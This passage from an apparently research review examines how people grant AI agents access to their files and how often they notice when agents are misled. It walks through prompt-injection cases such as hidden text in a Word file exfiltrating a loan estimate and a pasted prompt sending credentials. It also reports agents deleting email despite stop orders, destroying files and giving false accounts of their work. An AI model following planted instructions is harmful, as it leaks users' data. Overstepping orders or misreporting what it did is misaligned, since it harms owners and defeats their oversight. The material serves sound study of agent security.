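This second kind of error was more common. Only 3.0% of participants never shared unnecessary data, and nobody got every decision right. This was partly because they did not know what a task required. When they wrongly believed that the assistant needed an item, they shared it about 78% of the time. But they also shared 37.6% of the items that they had correctly judged unnecessary. "Unnecessary" means missing from the researchers' list for each tool, and a participant may occasionally have had a sensible reason to disagree with the list, but that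 can hardly explain a rate as high as 37.6%.

People under 25 chose "always share" in 35.0% of cases and people over 55 in 25.5%. Those who knew AI tools well shared more, those with more education shared less, and men and women barely differed. Privacy worries went with less sharing for travel but not for finance. Participants who named travel as an area of concern chose "always share" there in 20.3% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the whole sample. Those who named finance chose it there in 22.4% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the whole sample.

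Wu and colleagues also looked at how people respond when an agent requests unneeded data. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8% for these requests, and the proportion who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%. The researchers read the second change as a sign of growing caution, but it may be partly an artefact, because only five questions included unneeded data and people had fewer chances to choose "always share". The first change is more convincing, since having fewer questions should have lowered the proportion who chose "never share" at least once.

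### How well a model can guess the next answer

To spare people some of these decisions, Wu and colleagues built a model that predicts a person's answer from her earlier ones, a short description of her, and the answers of people who had chosen similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it made only high-confidence predictions, but those covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

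The test used only the standing answers, "always share" and "never share", and 69.3% of those were approvals, so a rule that approved everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. The model did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%, when it had no record of a person's choices. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% once it had that person's answers to between one and four requests, so its advantage over that rule comes from knowing something about the individual.

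The test also left out every "ask me next time" answer, which people presumably gave when they were least sure. Among the firm answers, the model did worst where a mistake would matter most. It was right 59.1% of the time about payment details and 76.4% of the time about cloud drives. Overall, it approved 15.2% of the items that people had refused. Because the model imitated each person's choices, even a perfectly accurate version would share too much for someone who already shares more than a task needs.

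### Where programmers draw the line

The software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues set firmer limits, at least in principle. Of the 107 who answered the permissions questions, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same about email and other personal information. Administrator rights, which let a program change almost anything on a computer, were ruled out by 56.1%. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether, though 69.2% were less likely to allow it than other actions.

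Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant access if the agent could only read. This makes sense for a programmer who mainly fears that the agent will damage a project, but less sense for the woman with the Downloads folder, whose bank statement is exposed as soon as the agent reads it. At least 59.8% of respondents must have both rejected access to sensitive data and been more willing to grant read-only access. These views are consistent as long as the person knows that the folder the agent can read contains nothing sensitive.

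Clear boundaries also made people more willing to grant access. In the survey, 82.2% were more willing in an isolated environment and 81.3% when the access was clearly limited. Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept credentials or particular commands off limits. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees set their own boundaries by using private browsing windows, clearing their history before a session, keeping a separate computer for the agent, or replacing the names in a document with codes and restoring them afterwards.

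These precautions can work, but they take some knowledge. For instance, a private window keeps the agent away from saved logins, but not from anything the user opens in that window. Few lay users would probably think of replacing the names in a document with codes, or bother to do it more than once.

### Signs of trust in tools and skills

Reputation also affects how much access people grant. Among the practitioners, 57.0% were more willing to give access if they trusted the tool or its vendor, from experience or by reputation, and 55.1% if the product had safeguards against risky actions. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees, whose trust grew slowly and was easily lost, judged an agent by the company behind it, by stories on social media and by whether its behaviour matched what the company had said.

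All of these signs concern the company that makes the agent, but a skill may come from anyone. A user who trusts Anthropic may download a stranger's skill and run it inside Cowork, where Anthropic's reputation is no guide to the instructions in the file. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and colleagues, which found that developers commonly copied skills and adapted the working instructions but left the rules about the agent's behaviour largely unchanged. This suggests that even people who can read a skill may adopt somebody else's rules without much thought.

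That research concerns developers and offers little evidence about why anyone picks one skill over another. The people described earlier who chose apps for their cloud storage went by logos, descriptions and names. If lay users choose skills the same way, they will be relying on things that the skill's author controls. Unlike an app, a skill is usually written in ordinary language, so a patient person could read it. But the step that sends a file somewhere may look much like the steps around it.

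### Stated caution and a working agent

All the answers about access so far are about imagined requests or self-reported habits. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) let 20 students use a real agent, OpenClaw, which can read and write files, run commands and send email. As computer science undergraduates, the students were not lay users, but they had little experience of delegating to an agent. They asked it to find a tuition deadline in a folder, write to a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit.

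Their trust depended heavily on the task. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. Their wish to be asked first averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for the others. The researchers had rated the assignment check as the task with the most at stake, so importance alone does not explain the difference. In that task, the agent only named a file, which the student could check before acting, while the email went straight to another person.

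OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to anyone, and all 20 students called this the riskiest part of the task, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret" and describe it as discomfort at an action the user would not have authorized. That description is not quite accurate, because the students had authorized sending an email but not its wording. The task was to draft and send one, and one student admitted having told the agent to send it but still expected a chance to read it first.

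The students were also uneasy about how the agent handled files. Eight were surprised that it had saved their schedule as a new file. Several disliked that it had read financial documents unrelated to the tuition deadline, although an agent looking for one date in a mixed folder sometimes has to open a document to determine whether it is relevant. These students seem to have pictured it going straight to the right file, as a person who knew the folder would.

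Afterwards, none of the students rejected OpenClaw altogether. Nine said they would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks. On average, they leaned towards agreeing that they would hesitate to connect their real accounts (3.85 out of 5). We don't know whether they would actually hesitate, because the researchers had decided in advance which folders and email account the agent could reach, and the documents were invented.

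These results come from different people answering different questions, so they can't show that people talk cautiously and then give agents everything. When asked about sensitive data in general, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never share it. Wu and colleagues' participants said "never" to only 16.9% of requests in finance, but each request was for a named item that a particular tool would use for a particular task. People may well refuse to share a category of data and then accept a specific request that comes with a purpose, but only a study that asked the same people both questions could establish this.

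The practitioner survey comes closer, because it asked the same people about their limits and their habits. It found that 61.7% had a firm rule about sensitive data, 20.6% said they approve requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. A person who approves by default can't be sure of keeping any rule. But the published percentages don't show whether anyone with a firm rule also approves by default or has become less careful. The 61.7% and the 33.6% add up to less than 100%, so those two groups could be different people.

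Individual cases suggest that the gap is real for some people. One practitioner gave an agent a whole workspace in order to change a single project, and it changed others too. The best evidence comparing the same people's judgments with their choices comes from Wu and colleagues, whose participants shared items they had themselves judged unnecessary, but the situation was imaginary and they had nothing to lose. Researchers would have to ask people for their limits and then record which of their own folders and accounts they connect to show a gap in actual access. None of these six studies did that, so the gap is plausible but unproven for lay users.

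Even such a record would need careful interpretation, because a person connecting an agent to her real files usually has to share a whole folder or account. Wu and colleagues let participants decide about one item at a time, so they could share a travel date and withhold a passport scan. Someone who wants help with an invoice in her Downloads folder can move it elsewhere first, or she can share the whole folder, including her bank statement and a letter from her clinic. If she shares the folder, that is not good evidence that she was happy for the agent to read the statement and the letter.

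## Which intuitions fail once an agent does the reading?

If the woman shares her whole Downloads folder, she will probably judge its contents as she always has. Her habits are based on the assumption that she reads a document before anything happens because of it. Several common intuitions depend on that assumption, or on others that don't hold when an agent does the reading. Researchers have rarely tested these intuitions on people who use agents. For most of the intuitions, there are interviews and surveys on how people think or behave, and tests that show what goes wrong with agents, but the connection between the two is an inference.

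### "Documents are passive, and only programs are dangerous"

Treating programs as riskier than documents is a good rule of thumb on a computer without an agent. A program does whatever it was written to do, while a document mostly has no effect until somebody reads it. An agent removes much of that difference, because a sentence in an invoice can affect what the agent does next. Scanning the file first doesn't help much, since antivirus software looks for malicious code and a planted sentence contains none. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a software project's introductory file that passes malware checks but still carries instructions for the model.

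The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated the problem in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files, then adds a Word file from the internet that is disguised as a skill for analysing real estate. The Word file contains instructions that the user cannot see. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, Cowork follows the hidden instructions and sends a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The estimate contains financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

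PromptArmor staged this attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but got a similar result from the stronger Opus 4.5 in a second scenario. It also reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found the underlying flaw in Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it.

Cowork restricted where data could go, but the approved destinations included Anthropic's own servers, where other customers also have accounts. Anthropic has since added a check that lets data through to those servers only as part of the user's own session. This closes the route the loan estimate took, but a model may still follow instructions it reads in a document.

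It is less clear how many lay users think documents are harmless to an agent. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in mid-2024. About 39% of those who used one at work had given it content they had not created, as had 35% of those who used one in their free time. An attack of this kind also requires the chatbot to be connected to another program, such as email or a calendar. Twelve percent had both shared such content and connected the chatbot at work, and 8% had done so in their free time.

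At work, neither confidence with technology nor worry about security predicted who uploaded other people's content. But the survey recorded only behaviour, so it doesn't show why people uploaded files. Someone may upload a stranger's PDF because she believes it can't do any harm, or because she thinks the risk is small enough to take.

### "I can see what a file says"

A careful user who opened the Word file before giving it to Cowork would have seen an ordinary document, because comments, metadata and hidden text don't appear on the screen.

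Web page text meant to give orders to AI systems is usually hidden from human visitors. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched a huge collection of public pages for such text and confirmed 15,387 examples. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers never display. Including those hidden by the page's design, 87% were invisible to visitors.

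The model, too, may receive no sign that the text was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages containing such instructions, and gave them each page in four formats. When the models received only the extracted words, they followed the planted instruction 3.9% of the time. When they received a snapshot that preserved the page's structure, they followed it 1.1% of the time, presumably because the structure gave some clue that the passage did not belong. They followed it no more often when they received the page's full code, but that result is less reliable because the code was so long that many runs failed before producing a summary.

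None of this involved users, so the failure is an inference from how agents read files. The inference is fairly safe, because even a careful reader can't see text that a page doesn't display. Checking the file first can even do harm if she then trusts it more.

### "Danger comes from strangers"

A stranger usually does write the planted text, but this intuition fails because the text can arrive by a route the user trusts. An agent searching a user's mailbox may read messages from anyone who has ever written to her. In their broadest data on the public web, Khodayari and colleagues found 2,124 planted instructions (17.6%) in material that outsiders had posted on somebody else's platform, such as job adverts. Another 220 were in comments and similar contributions from visitors. A user who recognises a job site still knows little about who wrote the adverts on it.

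Connectors raise the same difficulty. Anthropic warns that checking a connector does not check the data that comes through it. It also notes that a connector running on another company's servers can change after the user approves it, so a judgement that was sound at the time may later be out of date.

Sometimes an attack reaches the agent through the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff by emailing an employee what looked like a colleague's request for help. The email included a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Most of the prompt read like routine setup, but one step told Claude to send login credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then tried the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. There was little to trigger the model's defences, because they depend on what the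 user wants and the user had apparently asked for this.

Staff later shared the prompt in an internal chat to discuss it, until somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. They added a marker to the thread so they would know if an agent picked up the prompt.

This is direct evidence that a person can misjudge a request that seems to come from a colleague, but it concerns only one employee of an AI company. Lay users may well be at greater risk. The smartphone users who relied on a son or nephew to approve their apps would have no obvious reason to question a prompt the same relative forwarded in good faith.

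### "I have nothing worth stealing"

The Germans who pictured hackers as burglars doubted that their own computers held anything of value. They may have been right about their own files, but the files an agent can reach usually include other people's information too. The loan estimate in PromptArmor's demonstration is an example, since an estate agent's folder is full of clients' finances. A personal mailbox can hold friends' addresses and a sister's medical news. An agent that can send email is also useful to a fraudster, whatever is in the folder, because its messages come from an account that the user's contacts know.

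Attackers also don't need to pick a target, although people who hold this belief assume they do. Text planted on a web page affects whichever agent reads it, and the attacker need not know that the agent's owner exists. Attackers mostly don't tailor the wording either. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their examples.

Only 13 of the 15,387 examples were attempts to extract information, and nine of those targeted the model's own standing instructions rather than anything belonging to a user. By comparison, 1,521 were attempts to influence what an AI system says about something, for instance by promoting a product, demanding a positive review or presenting one page as the only reliable source. A person who asks an agent to choose a washing machine can lose money this way even if none of their files are worth stealing.

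People who think they are too uninteresting to be targeted are probably right that nobody is looking for them, but they would be wrong to conclude that they can safely connect everything to an agent. Interviews provide good evidence that people feel this way, but the interviewees were talking about hackers, and none of these studies measured whether people who believe they aren't targets give agents wider access.

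### "Harm needs an attacker"

Much of the recorded harm involves no attacker. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. They took 205 from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses with no reported harm.

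The table covers the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks. Each row leaves out reports that did not give the relevant detail.

| What the researchers recorded | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote or corrupted files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets such as passwords 17% |
| How the agent reacted | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
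| When the owner noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Whether the owner could recover | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

The researchers then looked for causes in all 290 reports, many of which had several. The model took a wrong action in 130, failed to follow an instruction in 56, and obeyed text planted by an outsider in only 21. Some of the wrong actions were misunderstandings, as when an agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive. Others went too far, as when an agent deleted all of a project's code instead of only the files it had created. Others were slips, as when an agent tried to remove a file named "~" and deleted the user's whole home folder, because many systems use that character as shorthand for the folder.

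The software around the model contributed to 218 cases, often because a safeguard blocked one way of doing something but left another open. In 105 cases the user's review failed, usually because they had turned approvals off.

Zhong and colleagues can't say how often this happens, because people post about dramatic losses but seldom about a folder that an agent sorted correctly, and nobody knows how many sessions the 290 reports came from. Nearly all the products involved are coding agents, which run powerful commands on a programmer's machine. Cowork's model can do less damage because code the agent runs can reach only the folders the user has shared. Still, personal files account for 14% of the reports with a known location, including documents an agent deleted from someone's iCloud storage.

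Agents also do harm unprompted in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a model-graded review of real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those where an automated check approved them. Both figures are far above the rate in everyday use because the review covered only flagged sessions.

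*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also provides some evidence from lay users. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, with no attacker involved. Participants who had written their own rules for the agent personally approved overreaching actions 133 times. Yan scripted the overreach, so the study can't show how often agents do this, but it shows that lay users will approve unrequested actions that come from the agent itself.

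### "If I tell it not to, it won't"

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta according to Fortune (2026), posted on social media that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email without her approval. In the posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. Her screenshot shows her ordering it to stop three times in three minutes while it continued. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she lost hundreds of emails.

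The same order had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In compaction, the agent software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary when a session grows too long for the model to take in, and the agent continues from there. Yue said the summary had lost her instruction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a different model and an invented inbox. They told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for permission, let the session run until the software compacted it, and then sent a message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30.

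The summary had kept the order in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, and in 28 of the 75 where the order was missing. When the researchers repeated the order straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Repeating an order evidently helps, but a model may still fail to follow an order it has just read.

Summaries seem particularly likely to lose this kind of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user requirements. About 81% survived compaction, but the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent that forgets what it is building can infer the rest from the half-finished work, but it couldn't infer from a half-sorted inbox that the owner wanted to be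 asked first.

Wang and colleagues reported a much lower survival rate of 17% across their wider tests. Most of those tests put a single order at the start of a very long conversation about other things, which is harder than a real session, where the user's requirements all concern the same project. The real sessions are therefore a better guide to typical use, while the inbox experiment is a better guide to what can happen when a user gives an order once and the job is large. Wang and colleagues also found a partial remedy. More than 90% of the user's orders survived when the software kept them in a separate list and added them to each summary.

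Compaction is only one reason an agent may not follow an instruction. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which an agent had not followed an instruction. In 38 of them the agent simply ignored an instruction, and in 28 an instruction had dropped out of its context (some reports involved both).

People rely on instructions to control agents. Shome and colleagues saw some first-time users write very detailed prompts to keep the agent from going astray, and Yue, who works on AI safety, relied on a one-sentence instruction to protect her own inbox. There is strong evidence from agents that such instructions can fail. In Cowork, typing "ask me before you send anything" works differently from setting the email tool to "Always ask", though the two may look equivalent. The typed instruction is more text for the model to process, and it can be lost when the conversation is summarized. Software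 outside the model enforces the setting, so it still applies if the reason for it is no longer in the model's context.

### "I would notice, and I could undo it"

In the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 83% of owners noticed the harm immediately. But the reports are bound to underrepresent unnoticed harm, because owners can't report a loss they haven't noticed. All the cases that owners never noticed came from security researchers, and typically involved an agent silently sending out passwords or similar secrets.

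The way agents fail also makes the damage harder to notice. After most of the harmful actions, the agent carried on as before, and one agent, just after erasing a file, declared that no problems had occurred. A user who relies on the agent's closing report would not learn of the damage. Overwriting, the most common kind of damage, leaves a file with the right name in the right place, so a glance at the folder shows nothing wrong. Anthropic notes that when planted text causes a leak, the activity log shows only a successful request that the agent had permission to make.

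In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 75.9% of participants said they check an agent's work, but they were overconfident about their ability to catch a problem. Noticing a problem quickly may not be enough either, since Yue saw what was happening within minutes and still lost the emails.

Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% describe a loss that the owner could not fully reverse. Lay users might do worse, because many of the easy recoveries depended on version control, a tool that programmers use to save successive states of a project, and few people have anything like it for their tax records. Some ordinary storage services do keep old versions of files automatically, though. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. This would help with overwriting and deletion, but not with leaks, which can't be undone.

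Little is known about what lay users expect to be able to undo. They may overestimate it because they have used the Recycle Bin and the undo command for years, but this is a guess.

### How common prompt injection is, and how often it works

Planted instructions are much rarer on the public web than PromptArmor's demonstration with a downloaded document might suggest. In 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Rates were lower on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones.

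Site owners had written most of the orders, often to stop AI companies from copying their content or to catch automated visitors, so many weren't attacks on users. The largest group were orders to produce garbage, such as strings of random numbers, which would spoil a summary but do little else.

These numbers are a minimum. The researchers searched public pages for known phrases, mostly in English, so they could not count orders with unusual wording or anything behind a login. They also cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious examples between November 2025 and February 2026. More importantly for the woman with the invoice, we can learn very little about email attachments from a count of web pages. An attacker who wants a particular person's files would send something to that person, and it would not be in any public archive.

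Planted orders also usually fail. In the summarising test, small models obeyed them 4.2% of the time across all formats, and commercial models of undisclosed size obeyed them 0.6% of the time. Most of the orders were crude, and the models had no tools to act with.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried more dangerous attacks on working agents in July 2026. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results, but did not see the 72 scenarios beforehand. Each scenario contained planted text meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing data or money, and the testers ran each one ten times. With automated review on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Without that review, the models themselves still resisted all but 0.09% of attempts on average.

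Results differ between products, however. In the same test, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own form of automated review, and 19.03% without it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated its review system, so a new test could give a different result.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is impressive, but it does not mean the risk is zero. The attempts repeated 72 scenarios, and by the usual statistical standard, zero successes in 72 is compatible with attacks working in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. The testers also developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and attackers do better when they can adjust their text to the model they are attacking. In a separate benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but after 100 attempts, each building on the last, the success rate was 5% to 6%. The July test used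 Claude Code, so it is only indirect evidence about Cowork.

For a lay user with a current model and automated review, a single line planted in an invoice will therefore most likely do nothing. The agent's own mistakes are probably the more common danger, as they were in the 290 reports. But an attacker can send the same line to a million people at almost no cost, so the attack may be worthwhile even if it very rarely succeeds.

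### Old intuitions that still help

Some of what people already know still applies, although they may have to act on it at a different time. A person suspicious of an unexpected attachment could once protect herself by not opening it. With an agent, the file is a risk as soon as it sits in a folder the agent is allowed to read, even if she never opens it herself, so she would have to delete it or move it elsewhere before starting the task. Wariness of unknown programs is still sensible, because an agent that downloads and runs one can do the same damage as a person who double-clicks it.

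Her best guide is still what she knows about her own life, such as whether she hired a roofer and what the job should cost. The agent may have no record of either. Calling the roofer on a number she already had works as well as before, but she has to call before the agent replies or pays.

The belief that there is nothing worth stealing can be true of a particular folder. Someone who puts 12 receipts in a new folder and shares only that folder limits what an attacker can steal and what an agent can ruin by mistake, unless her email is also connected to the agent. Backups help too, as long as the agent can't reach them. Several owners in the 290 reports recovered their files only because they had a backup.

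Two of the folk models Wash described also fit agents better than the rest. People who thought of viruses as buggy software already accepted that a program can destroy their work without anyone intending it, which fairly describes most of the 290 reports. People who expected thieves to find their details in a shop's database were used to the idea that their safety depends on whoever holds their data. Both groups would have less to unlearn than people who expect a hacker to single them out. Nobody seems to have tested whether either group behaves more carefully with an agent.

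## Do people notice when an agent has been misled?

The woman with the Downloads folder can protect herself with what she knows about her roofer only if she notices that something is wrong, but the agent's summary or draft reply may look ordinary. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that users must either trust the agent's own report or go through its record of actions. Several experiments have tested how often people in this position catch a problem. Most of the participants were programmers, technology workers or graduates, so applying the results to lay users requires some care.

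### Nine tasks with something wrong in each

*Are You Sure?* (February 2026) reports the largest experiment. In it, 303 people worked with agents on a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), which had a working email program, realistic CVs and a complete code project. Each person did three of nine tasks. The researchers had arranged for the agent to go wrong in every task, but they presented the tasks as ordinary jobs, such as choosing the best candidate for a post, and did not say beforehand that the study was about security.

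| Task | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Invisible text in a job advert made the agent spell "University" as "Universität" |
| Choose a job candidate | Invisible text in one CV inflated that person's qualifications |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high score |
| Assess a programmer's code | A comment in the code led the agent to a flawed assessment |
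| Answer a question from the web | A web page made the agent switch off its own search tool and invent citations |
| Suggest a software library | A planted guide led the agent to recommend a malicious one |
| Book a medical appointment and a flight | The agent put the user's recent heart surgery into the flight booking |
| Answer email | An email made the agent send personal information to the attacker, then delete both messages |
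| Compare ways to travel | Text from one ride company made the agent add $10 to a rival's price |

The flight booking needed no attacker. The agent carried private information from one task into another, which is overreach.

The researchers compared three kinds of warning. Some participants saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Others saw an icon and a short caution beside every reply from the agent. The rest got an alert when the agent produced something suspicious, and had to acknowledge the alert before going on. The researchers later asked all of them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output and, if so, what it was.

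People usually reported nothing odd, whichever of the three warnings they saw. They noticed something in 8.6% of cases with the opening disclaimer, 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. They correctly described the attack less often, in 2.7% of cases with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert.

### How far to trust these figures

According to the paper's methods section, the researchers randomly assigned 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but the results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The paper's overall noticing rate of 14.1% matches only the second set. Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never produce sizes that uneven. If the tables are right, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a properly randomised one.

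The paper also describes the noticing rates as shares of participants, but they only make sense as shares of tasks (47 of 549, 36 of 180 and 45 of 180). Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something at least once. That is still a minority, but "only 8.6% of participants" makes people sound more oblivious than they were. The reminder and the alert differ by only nine tasks, which could easily be chance. The gap between the disclaimer and either of the other warnings is much larger.

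Two features of the questionnaire probably raised the noticing rates. The researchers counted "unsure" as noticing. And in the published example, they asked whether anything had seemed odd, then described the attack and asked how severe it was. If they did this for every task, participants knew about one manipulated agent before they answered questions about the next.

The timing of the severity ratings also undermines the paper's conclusion that people know which tasks are risky but don't act more safely. Participants rated the attack on the medical report the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, and noticed only 7.3% of those attacks. But they gave that rating after learning what had happened, so it doesn't show that they saw the danger while working.

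Every group received a warning. But only 24% of the disclaimer group noticed the disclaimer, so the rate without any warning is probably not far below 8.6%.

The study can't measure false alarms because the agent misbehaved in every task. A participant who called everything suspicious would have had a perfect score. The design also gave the alert an unfair advantage, because it could never interrupt good work, as a real product's alert sometimes would, and participants had no chance to learn to ignore it.

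The participants were also not typical lay users, since 89.1% had a degree, 39.3% worked in IT or another technical job, and about half used AI every day. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of the attacks, compared with 10.7% for everyone else. Part of this difference may come from the tasks, because the researchers gave the coding and medical tasks to people with matching backgrounds.

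### Where an interruption helped

The alert made a large difference in some tasks and very little in others. People noticed a problem in 9.8% of the web search tasks with the disclaimer and 50% with the alert. For the email tasks, the figures were 9.3% and 15%. The same people did both tasks, so the contrast can't come from one task having more observant participants. The alert also raised the rate from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel.

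The researchers attribute this to the effort that checking takes. A person who gets an alert about a search result can open a citation and see whether it exists, and anyone who rereads the letter can easily spot "Universität". To find the inflated fare, a person would have to look up the rival company's price themselves. In the email task, the agent had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, so even a diligent person had little to examine.

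This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how hard each check was, and they seem to have come up with the explanation after seeing the results. Also, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 50% is roughly ten people and 15% is roughly three.

Some people who missed the attacks trusted agents more afterwards, especially those who had seen reminders or alerts. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The researchers think that people took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system. Participants who saw a warning, carried on, and found that nothing bad seemed to happen could reasonably conclude that the system was protecting them. In the alert group, people who had missed the attacks also found the session more pleasant than those who had noticed one (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5). However, a task that appears to go well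 probably raises trust even without a warning, and the study had no unwarned group to show by how much.

Technical professionals did no better than other participants. They noticed 6.8% of the attacks with the disclaimer, compared with 9.6% for everyone else, and also noticed slightly fewer with the reminder (18.4% against 21.5%) and the alert (22.2% against 26.5%). None of them noticed the malicious software library. The researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's output but took its process for granted. One participant trusted the AI with the logic and checked only for syntax errors.

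"Paradox" is too strong a word, because the differences are small enough to be chance and the technical professionals did more of the coding tasks. It is safer to say that a technical background gave no visible protection. People who said beforehand that they often double-check AI output noticed about the same share of attacks (8.3%) as those who said they seldom do (8.2%).

### Reading a message before it goes out

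The participants who come closest to lay users did a more everyday task, reviewing a message. For *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) recruited 300 American adults. Each imagined a situation, such as answering their mother's question about work, and wrote a reply. Then they read an agent's reply and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The researchers had picked agent replies that revealed too much, such as confidential company information or another job candidate's traumatic experience. Nobody had planted instructions, so this was overreach too.

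The researchers did not mention privacy until people had chosen. They then pointed out the sensitive details and asked how harmful revealing each one would be. On average, people's own drafts had revealed 15.7% of the details they now called harmful. The agent replies they had accepted revealed 55.0%. That figure counts "both are good" as accepting the agent's reply, which is fair if the agent would send its reply unless someone objected. The figure is 38.4% if we count only people who preferred the agent's reply.

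Only 28.3% kept their own version and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others talked about tone or wording. Some of them rejected the agent's reply simply because it didn't sound like them, and so avoided the privacy risk without citing it.

These participants had just written their own reply, which should have made them think about what belonged in it. Someone glancing at a draft on a phone would probably catch less. But people may judge a detail more harshly after a researcher explains who it could harm, so the 55.0% may include details they would not have minded at the time. The study also can't measure false alarms, because every agent reply contained a leak.

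### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

Even without hidden text, a website can mislead an agent through dark patterns, which are designs that push visitors towards choices they would not otherwise make. A common one is a pre-ticked box for sharing the visitor's data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation websites, each with one dark pattern. Their 22 participants, all but one with at least a bachelor's degree, did eight tasks themselves. For the other eight, they supervised OpenAI's Operator by watching recordings, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

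On ten of the 16 sites, people avoided the trap more often when supervising an agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often on four sites and less often on two. The paper's text reports an improvement on 14, which seems to include the four ties. Some gains were large, such as the rise in avoidance from 33.3% to 80.0% for the ticked box. However, only about 11 people saw each site in each condition, so one person's choice shifts a rate by around nine points.

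Some of this success was due to the agent. In earlier runs without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 traps and stopped to ask the user on the other five. If the recordings resembled those runs, a supervisor could succeed on 11 sites by letting the video play. The five sites where Operator asked are a better test of human judgement. On those, people avoided the trap 54% of the time on average when supervising and 33% when working alone. Supervisors still fell for the trap nearly half the time, even though the agent had asked for help. On a site that made registration look compulsory, people avoided the trap less often when supervising (25%) than when working alone (40%).

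People were also slightly less aware of the manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. They said they had noticed none in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of solo tasks. Supervisors tended to look only where the agent went. One participant said of an item the agent had clicked on, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had chosen as it did.

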